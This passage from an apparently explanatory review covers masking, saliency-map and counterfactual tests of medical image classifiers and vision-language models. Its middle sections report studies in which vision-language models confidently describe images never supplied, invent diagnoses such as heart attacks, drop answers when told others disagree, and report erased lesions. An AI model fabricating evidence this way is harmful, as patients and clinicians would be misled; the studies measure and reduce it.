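As the blacked-out area was enlarged, the AUC for most conditions fell furthest only when the mask covered most of the picture, and the classifier detected pneumonia better than chance until the whole image was covered. In the reverse test, the visible window had to extend well beyond the lungs before the classifier performed nearly as well as it did on complete X-rays. Some of the signal therefore seems to lie beside the lungs and some near the edge of the film.

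If the networks without lungs had learned the habits of one hospital, they should fail at another. The researchers tested this on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, with these AUCs:

| Training images | Effusion | Enlarged heart | Pneumonia | Partial collapse | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs blacked out | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Complete | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
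| Only lungs | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The networks trained on images without lungs failed, but those trained on lungs alone did hardly better. All the test images were complete X-rays, which only the networks in the middle row had seen in training. Those networks give the fairest test, and their AUC for effusion had been at least 0.85 on PadChest.

A radiology resident with five years' experience also read 75 of the X-rays, three for each combination of condition and version. The images with the lungs hidden contained 35 cases of the conditions, and the resident found 2. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are blacked out. This suggests that the networks used something a doctor wouldn't, but the share of cases found can't be compared directly with an AUC, because a cautious radiologist may report very few cases and still rank patients well. The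 resident also had trouble with complete X-rays, partly because the direction of the beam wasn't given.

### Signs outside the mask and outlines that leak

A mask can leave ordinary medical evidence visible. Masking the lungs still leaves the heart, which sits between them, and Sourget and colleagues point out that effusion can also remain visible because it collects in the space around the lungs. Similarly, an earlier study detected glaucoma in photographs with the optic disc removed. Glaucoma damages nerve fibres that spread across the retina, so it could legitimately be detected from that damage.

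The outline of the mask can also give away the diagnosis. Write M(x) for a mask that is 1 inside the hidden region of image x and 0 elsewhere. The masked image is

$$x_{\text{masked}}=\big(1-M(x)\big)\cdot x$$

The mask depends on the image, and anyone can recover it by looking at which pixels are black. The masked image therefore contains at least as much information about the disease as the outline does. For instance, if the outlining program stops where the fluid begins, an effusion changes the shape of the black area, and a network could diagnose the effusion from that shape.

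The rectangles were meant to remove this shape information. AUCs were high with the rectangle blacked out, so the detailed outline isn't the whole explanation. But a rectangle fitted to the lungs still shows how tall and wide they are. Using the same rectangle for every patient, or giving each X-ray a mask drawn for another patient, would prevent that.

Even networks trained on masked images seem to benefit from a little context around the lungs. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 10,486 images from ChestX-ray14, using either complete X-rays or X-rays masked to show only the lungs and a narrow or wide margin around them. For one network design, the average AUC over five findings was 0.794 on complete X-rays, 0.786 with the narrow margin and 0.792 with the wide one. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but the narrow margin did worse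 with both designs, and the AUC fell most for pneumonia. X-rays of the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which may have inflated all the scores.

So the lungs alone are nearly enough for diagnosis by a network trained on them, and Sourget and colleagues found that the surroundings alone are also enough for many diagnoses. As with the bands of detail in the race experiments, these results don't show which part a network trained on complete X-rays uses.

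### The right place and the wrong feature

Sourget and colleagues' second task, detecting glaucoma, at first looked like a success. They used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 retinal photographs from three cameras, and trained networks on versions of the images with and without the optic disc. Each AUC is for a network trained and tested on the same version.

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
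| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

The signal seems to be in the disc, where an eye doctor would look. But the sign of glaucoma there is an enlarged hollow, not a large disc. To check whether size alone affected the networks, the researchers enlarged the masks for one class of patients and left the other class's masks unchanged.

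For the networks trained on cut-out discs, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement of the cut-out and stayed there. The hollow and the disc were unchanged, so the perfect separation did not come from the sign doctors use. Sourget and colleagues conclude that disc size affects the output. But even a slight enlargement exposes a thin ring of retina that no training image had contained, and the networks may have responded to that instead.

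A network can use the right part of an image but the wrong feature within it. Masking tests where the evidence lies, but to find out how the network uses that evidence, a researcher has to change something inside the region. The result may not apply to the networks trained on complete photographs. A cut-out surrounds the disc with black, which makes its size unusually easy to measure, so the masking itself may have led the networks to rely on it. Disc size also varies between populations, so a network that used it could do worse on patients from populations that were rare in its training set.

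### Answers without any image

When the whole image is blacked out, an ordinary classifier gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. A vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and writes an answer, still receives the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent such models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time.

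The researchers call these descriptions mirages. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that didn't exist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed haemorrhages in a missing photograph of a retina. Adding the common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence made mirages more frequent in nearly every model. Mirages were less common in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without attaching any image. The model invented diseases more often than it reported normal results or refused to answer, and the common ones included heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which probably encouraged the model to answer, but a failed upload could create the same situation in practice.

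Many answers were nevertheless correct. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The no-image figures come from the researchers' counts of correct answers. The last column shows accuracy after they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image.

| Model | Questions | No image | With image | With image, remaining questions |
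|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on the two biomedical sets was slightly smaller than the accuracy the images added. Asadi and colleagues write that the accuracy without images was always larger.

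They also report that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, averaged over six sets of questions. Dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them makes the models look less dependent on images than they are, because guessing gets some answers right. GPT-5.1 kept 67% of its accuracy on MedXpertQA. Questions in that set have five options, so guessing gives 20%, and subtracting that from the model's accuracy with and without images lowers the share to 52%. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scored 70% with images and 50% by guessing without them would appear to keep 71% of its accuracy.

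To test how well a model could answer from the wording of questions alone, the researchers trained a small language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On new questions from the same source, it beat the leading vision-language models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the model, the radiologists hadn't studied 100,000 questions from that source. The result is strong evidence that the questions contain clues to their answers, but little evidence about whether the other models use the X-rays.

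When GPT-5.1 was told that the image was missing and that it should guess, its accuracy fell on all three sets in the table and in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if an image were there picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. Or the instruction may have made the model more cautious. In either case, people who write test questions often use a guessing prompt to find those that don't need the image, and they will miss some.

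### Why this doesn't show that models ignore images

Suppose a question mentions a fall and a painful wrist and asks whether the X-ray shows a fracture. A model can answer "yes" from either the text or the X-ray. A correct answer without the X-ray shows that the text was sufficient, but the model might still change its answer if given an X-ray of an intact bone. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

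Their own results suggest that models do use the images. Each model had answered all of the remaining questions wrongly without the image. A model that ignored images and always gave the same answer to the same question would get them all wrong again. Chance differences between runs would correct some answers, but hardly enough to explain the scores of 67.1% and 72.8% on MMMU-Pro. The MicroVQA scores are close to what guessing would give, so the images may have helped very little there. The remaining questions are unusually hard, because the filter also removes easy questions and those answered correctly by luck.

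Smaller models also lose accuracy without images. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), removing the images from medical questions lowered accuracy by 6.9 to 19.6 percentage points. Two models fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to choose the same answer position. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that blank images cut accuracy by about a quarter in five models and lowered their written-reasoning scores by 30–51%.

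A mirage is harder to detect when an image is present, because a model could describe an imagined picture that happens to resemble the real one. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations of two open models. They labelled an answer a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. But an answer that both the text and the image support would get that label even if the model had used the image.

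Their most accurate probes used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached up to 98% accuracy. The labels also came from comparing these two conditions, which makes the result less impressive. The researchers hypothesize that some mirages come from the wording of the question and others from a false picture formed inside the model, and they say this needs testing by intervention.

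### Blank images and wrong images

A more direct test keeps the question fixed and changes the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave four models 400 medical questions with the right image, a blank one, a shuffled one or none. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 56.5% with the right image, 43.5% with a blank one and 34.5% with none. A version trained further on medical images scored 58.8%, 46.3% and 54.8% in the same three conditions. Removing the image lowered this version's score by only 4 points, but blanking it lowered the score by 12.5, so the result depends on how the researcher withholds the image.

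They also swapped each image for a similar one with a different recorded answer, using larger sets of questions. This lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The difference may be partly due to how they chose the replacements. Chest X-rays look much alike, and the replacement needed a different recorded answer but apparently not the same question. An X-ray with the answer "yes" to a question about effusion could be replaced by one with the answer "no" to a question about fractures, even if both showed an effusion. The original answer would then still be correct.

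A model's response may mention that an image is blank and still give an answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model pointed out the blank image on 35 of 60 questions from an Italian medical examination but declined to answer only four to six. How firmly it held to its answers was also a poor indication of whether it had been given the real image. When the researchers told it that others disagreed, it abandoned 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% without it.

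### Training models to decline

One remedy is to check each answer before showing it to the user. Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, used a separate network to measure how well the image matched the question. Fourteen models had mirage rates of 57.3–75.0%, and withholding answers when the match was poor lowered the rate to 7.5%.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, instead changed the training. They argue that ordinary training gives models too little reason to use the image. With A for the answer, V for the image and Q for the question, they prove that the best model that ignores the image has a loss only this much higher than the best model overall:

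$$L_{\text{text only}}-L_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the image always settles the answer and half the answers to a question are "yes", ignoring the image raises the cross-entropy loss by 0.69, compared with only 0.33 if 90% are "yes". Training data also rarely include blank or mismatched images, so the loss does little to discourage a model from answering when it gets one.

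In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues took the part of the model that connects the image network to the language model and trained it to match images with questions. Then they paired each question with four images: the right one, a blank one, and two wrong ones, one from the same field and one from a different field. The model had to answer when shown the right image and decline when shown any of the others. On 1,000 new questions, this method lowered mirage rates from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1% across ten models, some of which they trained more than once.

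Wrong images from the same field remained the hardest. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average mirage rate over four training runs fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images from the same field. Training also made the model decline to answer about the right image more often, 14.8% of the time instead of 2.6%. In one run, another model declined 44.3% of the time.

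The researchers then repeated the second stage of training on its own, with different examples, and measured the results on 500 other questions:

| Training examples | Mirages, blank image | Mirages, same field | Mirages, different field | Declined with right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
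| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The third row shows that the blank-image control can be misleading. A model that has learned to recognise blank images passes it perfectly but still answers more than 90% of questions when shown the wrong image.

The researchers used another language model to label which answers were mirages. Its labels matched human labels only moderately well, and it tended to label too many answers as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. The comparison between training methods should be more reliable than the rates, since the ranking stayed the same when the researchers re-estimated the rates for five versions from human labels.

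### Erased lesions and the newest models

The newest commercial models also pass the blank-image test but do much worse on a harder one. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them in November 2026, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4. Given a plain grey image, none reported the finding and all asked for a better image. They had explicit permission to ask, unlike the models in *Mirage*, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

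The researchers then erased 219 lesions from colonoscopy images, X-rays and other scans. They filled in each lesion with a program that imitates the surrounding tissue. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. Counting both "absent" and a referral to a doctor as a denial, they scored each model by

$$\text{ESG}=\Pr(\text{denied}\mid\text{lesion erased})-\Pr(\text{denied}\mid\text{control edit})$$

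The score, called the evidence sensitivity gap, is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to signs of editing. It is 1 for a model that outputs "no lesion" whenever the lesion has been erased and never when it is intact.

The nine models were right on 82.9–88.8% of the images with a lesion, but still reported a lesion on 41.1–61.6% of the images where it had been erased. The gap between the two rates ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. So the models respond to the lesion, but something else is often enough for them to report one. Changing the instructions or asking for more reasoning didn't solve the problem.

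The erasure sometimes failed. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist looked at 36 of the erased images without knowing which had been edited, and still saw the finding in 16. The models reported the finding 64.6% of the time in those 16 images and 43.3% of the time in the 20 that the specialists accepted as free of it. Leftover signs therefore explain some of the errors but probably not all, though 20 images is a small sample. Some questions also asked only whether there was an abnormality, and "yes" is correct if the image contains a different one.

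Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on edited images of this kind. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions, and its gap was 0.76. But on 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was 0.24, the same as before training. Much of what it learned seems to apply only to edited images.

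## Maps of important regions made by perturbing the image

Gurram and colleagues knew which lesions to erase because experts had marked them. When nobody knows which parts of an image a classifier relies on, a researcher can hide each part in turn, record how much the score changes, and combine the results into an attribution map.

### Occlusion

The simplest way to make such a map is called occlusion:

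1. Run the classifier on the original image.
2. Cover a small window of the image with a filler, such as plain grey.
3. Run the classifier again and record how far the score falls.
4. Move the window and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
5. Colour each position by the fall in the score.

For a window r, with x₋ᵣ for the image with that window covered, the value on the map is

$$A_r=f(x)-f(x_{-r})$$

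*Exploring a Structural Basis for Delayed Rod-Mediated Dark Adaptation* used occlusion to study a network that predicted from cross-sectional scans of the retina how long an eye takes to adapt to the dark. The researchers centred a window of 16 × 6 pixels on every pixel in turn and replaced the pixels inside it with their average brightness. The resulting map showed which areas made the predicted time longer and which made it shorter.

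Each position needs a separate run of the classifier, so a map this dense would take 50,176 runs for a CheXNet input. A more serious problem is that occlusion hides only one region at a time and ignores how regions work together (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*). On an X-ray with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, the map for an OR classifier may therefore highlight neither.

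Fong (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the moving window with a search for the best mask. The mask m gives every pixel u a value between 0 (replace it with the filler b) and 1 (keep it):

$$\Phi(x;m)(u)=m(u)\,x(u)+\big(1-m(u)\big)\,b(u)$$

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to lower the score while hiding as little of the image as possible. The mask can cover the lung and the drain together, so it can reveal what occlusion misses in the OR classifier. But the search resembles an adversarial attack and may find a mask that exploits a quirk of the network. Rahman and colleagues add that poorly chosen settings can make the map meaningless.

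### LIME and SHAP

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, hides random combinations of regions:

1. Divide the image into patches of neighbouring, similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches hidden.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
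5. Colour each patch by its coefficient in the formula.

With sᵢ = 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, the formula is

$$g(s)=w_0+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

The map shows the coefficients wᵢ. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same image can give different maps. A linear formula also can't represent the effect of two patches that matter only in combination.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are regions of the image, and v(S) is the classifier's output when only the regions in the set S are visible. For an image with n regions, forming the set N, the Shapley value of region i is

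$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big]$$

We start with every region hidden and uncover them one at a time. The Shapley value of region i is the average rise in the output when region i appears, taken over all possible orders.

An image with two regions has only two orders. Suppose that one region shows a collapsed lung, the other shows a chest drain, and the raw value is −3 with both hidden and 3 with either or both visible. If the lung appears first, it adds 6 and the drain then adds 0. If the drain appears first, it adds 6 and the lung adds 0. So

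$$\varphi_{\text{lung}}=\tfrac12(6)+\tfrac12(0)=3,\qquad \varphi_{\text{drain}}=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(6)=3$$

The two values add up to 6, the difference between the output for the complete image and the output with everything hidden. Shapley values always add up to this difference. The table shows the same calculation for the three rules from the earlier lung and drain example.

| Rule | Neither visible | Lung only | Drain only | Both visible | Occlusion value of each | Shapley value of each |
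|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Effects add up | −3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Both are necessary | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

In the top row, SHAP detects the reliance that occlusion misses. But it gives the same map for the top and bottom rows, although those two classifiers would give different outputs for a patient with an untreated pneumothorax. LIME also gives both rows the same map if all four versions of the image are weighted equally. Telling the two rules apart requires all four outputs, which a map reduces to two numbers.

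Fifty regions can be combined in more than 10¹⁵ ways, so SHAP programs estimate the values. Kernel SHAP tries a sample of combinations and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values. Other versions, including the one in the validation study described below, use gradients.

Grad-CAM, the most common method for mapping important regions in medical imaging, uses gradients instead of perturbations. It weights each activation map in a late layer by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. This takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, but the result is coarse, often about 10 × 10 cells stretched over the whole image.

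### What to put in the hidden region

When part of an image is replaced, a classifier responds to the filler as well as to the loss of what was there. Air looks dark on an X-ray, for example, so a black patch over a healthy lung might raise the score for pneumothorax. Blur looks more natural but mainly removes small structures, as the mammogram filters showed. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) argues that anatomically implausible fillers act like adversarial perturbations. Its method fills the gap with tissue generated from the surrounding image.

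In *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images*, Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2019) tested a generated healthy patch on retinal scans and brain MRI. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, on healthy images only. Given a diseased scan, it should produce the nearest healthy version, which serves as the filler b in Fong's formula.

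One classifier detected three problems in retinal scans: fluid within the retina, fluid beneath it, and detachment of the layer of pigment cells. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) reports that replacing parts of the scan with a constant value produced the worst maps. Blurring them worked fairly well, but only for small structures, and replacing them with healthy-looking tissue produced maps that closely matched the diseased areas. The survey still judged that no method had produced satisfactory explanations.

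The comparison favours the healthy filler in two ways. Uzunova and colleagues scored the maps against outlines of the disease, so a map that highlights disease scores well even if the classifier used something else. A healthy filler also changes the image mostly where it looks diseased. If the classifier relied on a feature that healthy patients have too, the autoencoder might reproduce that feature, and covering it would have no effect.

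The choice of filler doesn't always matter much. In the study of dark adaptation, filling the window with shuffled pixels or black gave similar maps, as did changing the window's size. A researcher can also test a filler by applying it where it should make no difference. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* did this by filling random regions of skin images with generated skin. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it detected, fell only from 0.902 to 0.870, although the estimated probability of malignancy dropped by 0.2 or more for a few images.

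### Where, what and whether the answer is right

Fong writes that such maps summarise where networks "look" for evidence. A network processes every pixel, so in a perturbation map "look" can only mean that a particular change to that part of the image affects the output. Another test is needed to find out what the network used there. A map centred on the optic disc would look equally convincing whether a glaucoma classifier measured the hollow in the disc or, like the networks trained on cut-out discs, responded to the size of the cut-out.

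A map does not always show whether the answer is right, even when a doctor can see that the highlighted area makes no sense. A classifier can find the right area and misread it, or give a correct diagnosis because of a chest drain. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, November 2026) tested whether maps help to detect errors.

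They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14, one with CheXNet's design (DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16). The test images came from three sites. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital, which also supplied the training set, provided 21,834 X-rays, Stanford provided 720, and two hospitals in Hanoi, which the study counts as one site, provided 3,000. Each network classified every X-ray as showing or not showing each of 12 findings, except at Stanford, where the labels covered only eight of them. That makes 303,768 decisions per network.

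Both networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new sites, but their thresholds for a positive answer worked poorly there. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at the NIH and only 0.8% at Stanford. Between 47% and 66% of the positive answers were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a warning about individual errors would have been useful.

Chapagai and colleagues first checked whether the highest point of each Grad-CAM map lay inside the area that radiologists had outlined. For 520 findings at Stanford, it did in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline in 88.8% of cases. The networks had missed some of these findings, and in those cases there may have been little evidence for the maps to highlight. Across all the outlined findings at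 Stanford, the rate was 54.1% for DenseNet-121 and 36.8% for the transformer. Counting only the findings that each network had reported raised DenseNet-121's rate to 68.7% but lowered the transformer's to 15.1%.

The next test measured how far each map concentrated on the chest. Chapagai and colleagues call this anatomical enrichment:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's total inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

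If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, E is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. DenseNet-121's median E was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong positive answers.

The table shows each score's AUC for ranking DenseNet-121's correct positive answers above its wrong ones. Confidence is how far the network's output was above the threshold.

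| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment, Grad-CAM | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Enrichment, LIME | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |
| Enrichment, SHAP | 0.454 | – | 0.556 |

The LIME and SHAP values come from at most 500 X-rays per site because those methods are slow. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP enrichment stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 everywhere, and Grad-CAM enrichment did not exceed 0.536.

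The researchers then built an error detector from the network's confidence and from how well its outputs agreed on an X-ray and its mirror image. They calibrated the detector on half of the NIH test patients, with and without Grad-CAM enrichment. Enrichment never raised the AUC by more than 0.008, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. In Hanoi, it lowered the AUC for DenseNet-121 by 0.023. This test didn't include LIME or SHAP.

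The detector got worse because the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed. At the NIH, among DenseNet-121's answers with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, answers with more concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP enrichment shifted in the same direction for this network, so Grad-CAM alone didn't cause the change. The relation did not reverse for the transformer.

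The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Within single findings, the median AUC for DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, both close to chance. The pooled relation could therefore reverse if the network reported different findings, or was wrong about each at a different rate. Pooling different lesions similarly hid the effect of blur on mammograms. Errors in the NIH labels may also have contributed, because some answers counted as wrong may have been right.

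Recalibrating with labelled X-rays from each new site didn't make enrichment useful for detecting wrong positive answers. It did help detect missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. Confidence was more useful than enrichment. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet-121's positive answers in Hanoi cut the share of wrong ones from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment cut it to 50.3%.

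There is a mathematical reason not to treat DenseNet-121's map as an independent check on its answer. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative values, the map M adds up to

$$\sum_{u,v}M(u,v)=HW(z-b)$$

where H and W are the map's height and width, z is the raw value for the finding and b is a constant. The map therefore shows how the evidence behind the score is distributed over the image. If a network is confidently wrong, it has found strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest too.

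But enrichment is a crude measure. The region that counts as the chest includes both lungs, the heart and the space between them, with a margin around the edge, so a network that reported pneumothorax because of a chest drain could score as well as one that used the edge of the lung. The results are strong evidence against using concentration on the chest as a warning of errors, but measuring overlap with the finding itself, or disagreement between methods, might work better. Chapagai and colleagues also didn't test whether radiologists could detect errors by looking at the maps.

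### Finding candidate shortcuts

Maps are more useful for suggesting what to test. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* gives an example of an unintended cue: Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a photograph classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag. It also reports that one of Uzunova and colleagues' retinal classifiers had learned the difference between two datasets, one of patients and one of healthy people. A single strange map can be enough to make a researcher suspect that a classifier relies on such a cue, and they can then check by changing the suspected feature.

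This works best when the shortcut is visible and confined to one place. For less obvious shortcuts, Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR in 2025, which compares region rankings over a whole dataset. It extends the comparison of a disease classifier with a sex classifier by adding a third network:

1. Train a baseline network to detect the disease, using a training set in which the disease is about equally common in men and women.
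2. Train another network on the same images to predict sex.
3. Make attribution maps for these two networks and for the disease classifier under test.
4. Divide every image into the same regions, rank the regions by importance, and take each region's median rank over all images.
5. Measure how far the tested classifier and the sex classifier agree beyond what the baseline explains.

The last step uses a partial correlation. With T for the tested classifier, S for the sex classifier, B for the baseline and r for an ordinary correlation between two rankings, it is

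$$\rho_{TS\cdot B}=\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Suppose T correlates with the baseline B at 0.6, and S correlates with B at 0.5. If T and S correlate at 0.3, their partial correlation is 0, because their shared similarity to the baseline accounts for all of their agreement. If T and S correlate at 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.72. OSCAR also calculates how much each region contributes to the partial correlation, which gives a map of where the shortcut may lie.

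Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on shortcuts they had created. In their chest X-ray training set, 4,975 of the 5,000 images with an effusion came from women, and 4,975 of the 5,000 without one came from men. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the image, and it fell towards zero as they made the training set more balanced. The AUC of a probe for sex on ResNet-50's activations hardly changed, from 0.924 for the most skewed training set to 0.909 for the balanced one. OSCAR therefore responded to the change in training much more clearly than the probe, which measures what the network encodes.

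In face photographs, where the researchers had linked blond hair to women, OSCAR highlighted the lower part of the face. On chest X-rays, the highlighted regions spread over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue may be part of the signal, but a region map can't confirm that.

They then reduced the suspected regions' influence inside the network and increased the influence of regions more closely linked to the intended task. As a control, they applied the same weights in shuffled positions. The table shows the network's accuracy on whichever combination of sex and label it classified worst.

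| Images | Network | Original | OSCAR weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| Faces | InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Chest X-rays | InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For faces, this is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the regions changed the network's errors and the same weights in the wrong places helped much less. The chest X-ray results are much weaker. Achara and colleagues suggest this is partly because effusions don't always appear in the same place, so a fixed set of weights can't match their location well.

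To use OSCAR, a researcher must also name the suspected attribute in advance and have images that line up with one another. Its main results depend on Grad-CAM, although Achara and colleagues saw similar behaviour with another attribution method on a vision transformer. The shortcuts in these experiments were extreme, so OSCAR may be less reliable for the weaker associations found in ordinary hospital data.

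## Editing one feature at a time

A saliency map can suggest that a classifier relies on a chest drain, but the closest thing to a direct test is a counterfactual image in which only the drain has changed. The researcher chooses which feature to change, unlike in a PGD attack, and the image still looks like a real X-ray, unlike one with the drain covered by a black mask.

Some features are simple enough to change by hand. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, tested classifiers that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative training images came from different collections, with different styles of laterality marker, the letter that shows which side of the patient is which. DeGrave swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative one, the raw value z rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the score from about one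 in a million to 0.50. On the positive one, z fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still gives a score of 0.99. As a control, DeGrave swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Nearly all had less effect, so the seams left by the edit don't explain the result.

DeGrave cropped the X-rays to their central 75% to remove the markers and trained new classifiers on the cropped images. These did no better on images from other hospitals, probably because they could still use other differences between the collections as shortcuts, such as how patients were positioned.

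### How a generator removes a drain

A drain crosses the ribs and lung, so anyone who erases it has to fill in what lay behind it. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* does this with a diffusion model, guided by a separate classifier that has learned to recognise drains:

1. Add random noise to the X-ray, but stop while the anatomy is still recoverable.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise, and subtract it to get a rough clean image.
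3. Run the drain classifier on the clean image and compute how each pixel should change to make a drain less likely. Add a penalty for departing from the original X-ray.
4. Remove a little of the noise and shift the image in that direction.
5. Repeat until no noise remains. From about halfway, find where the clean image differs most from the original, and restore everything outside that area.

With x₀ for the original image, ε for the noise and a number ᾱ that shrinks as the noise grows, the noisy image in step 1 and the clean estimate in step 2 are

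$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar x_t=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. Reversing the aim in step 3 adds a drain instead. The disease classifier under test plays no part in the editing. If it did, the search could turn into an adversarial attack on it.

To check the method, the researchers trained disease classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the device. The 100% classifier should rely on the device most, and the 50% classifier hardly at all. They then removed the device from test images that had it, added it to those that didn't, and averaged the change in each classifier's score.

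| Disease and device | Diseased patients with device | AUC, same mix as training | AUC, balanced test set | Fall in score when removed | Rise in score when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
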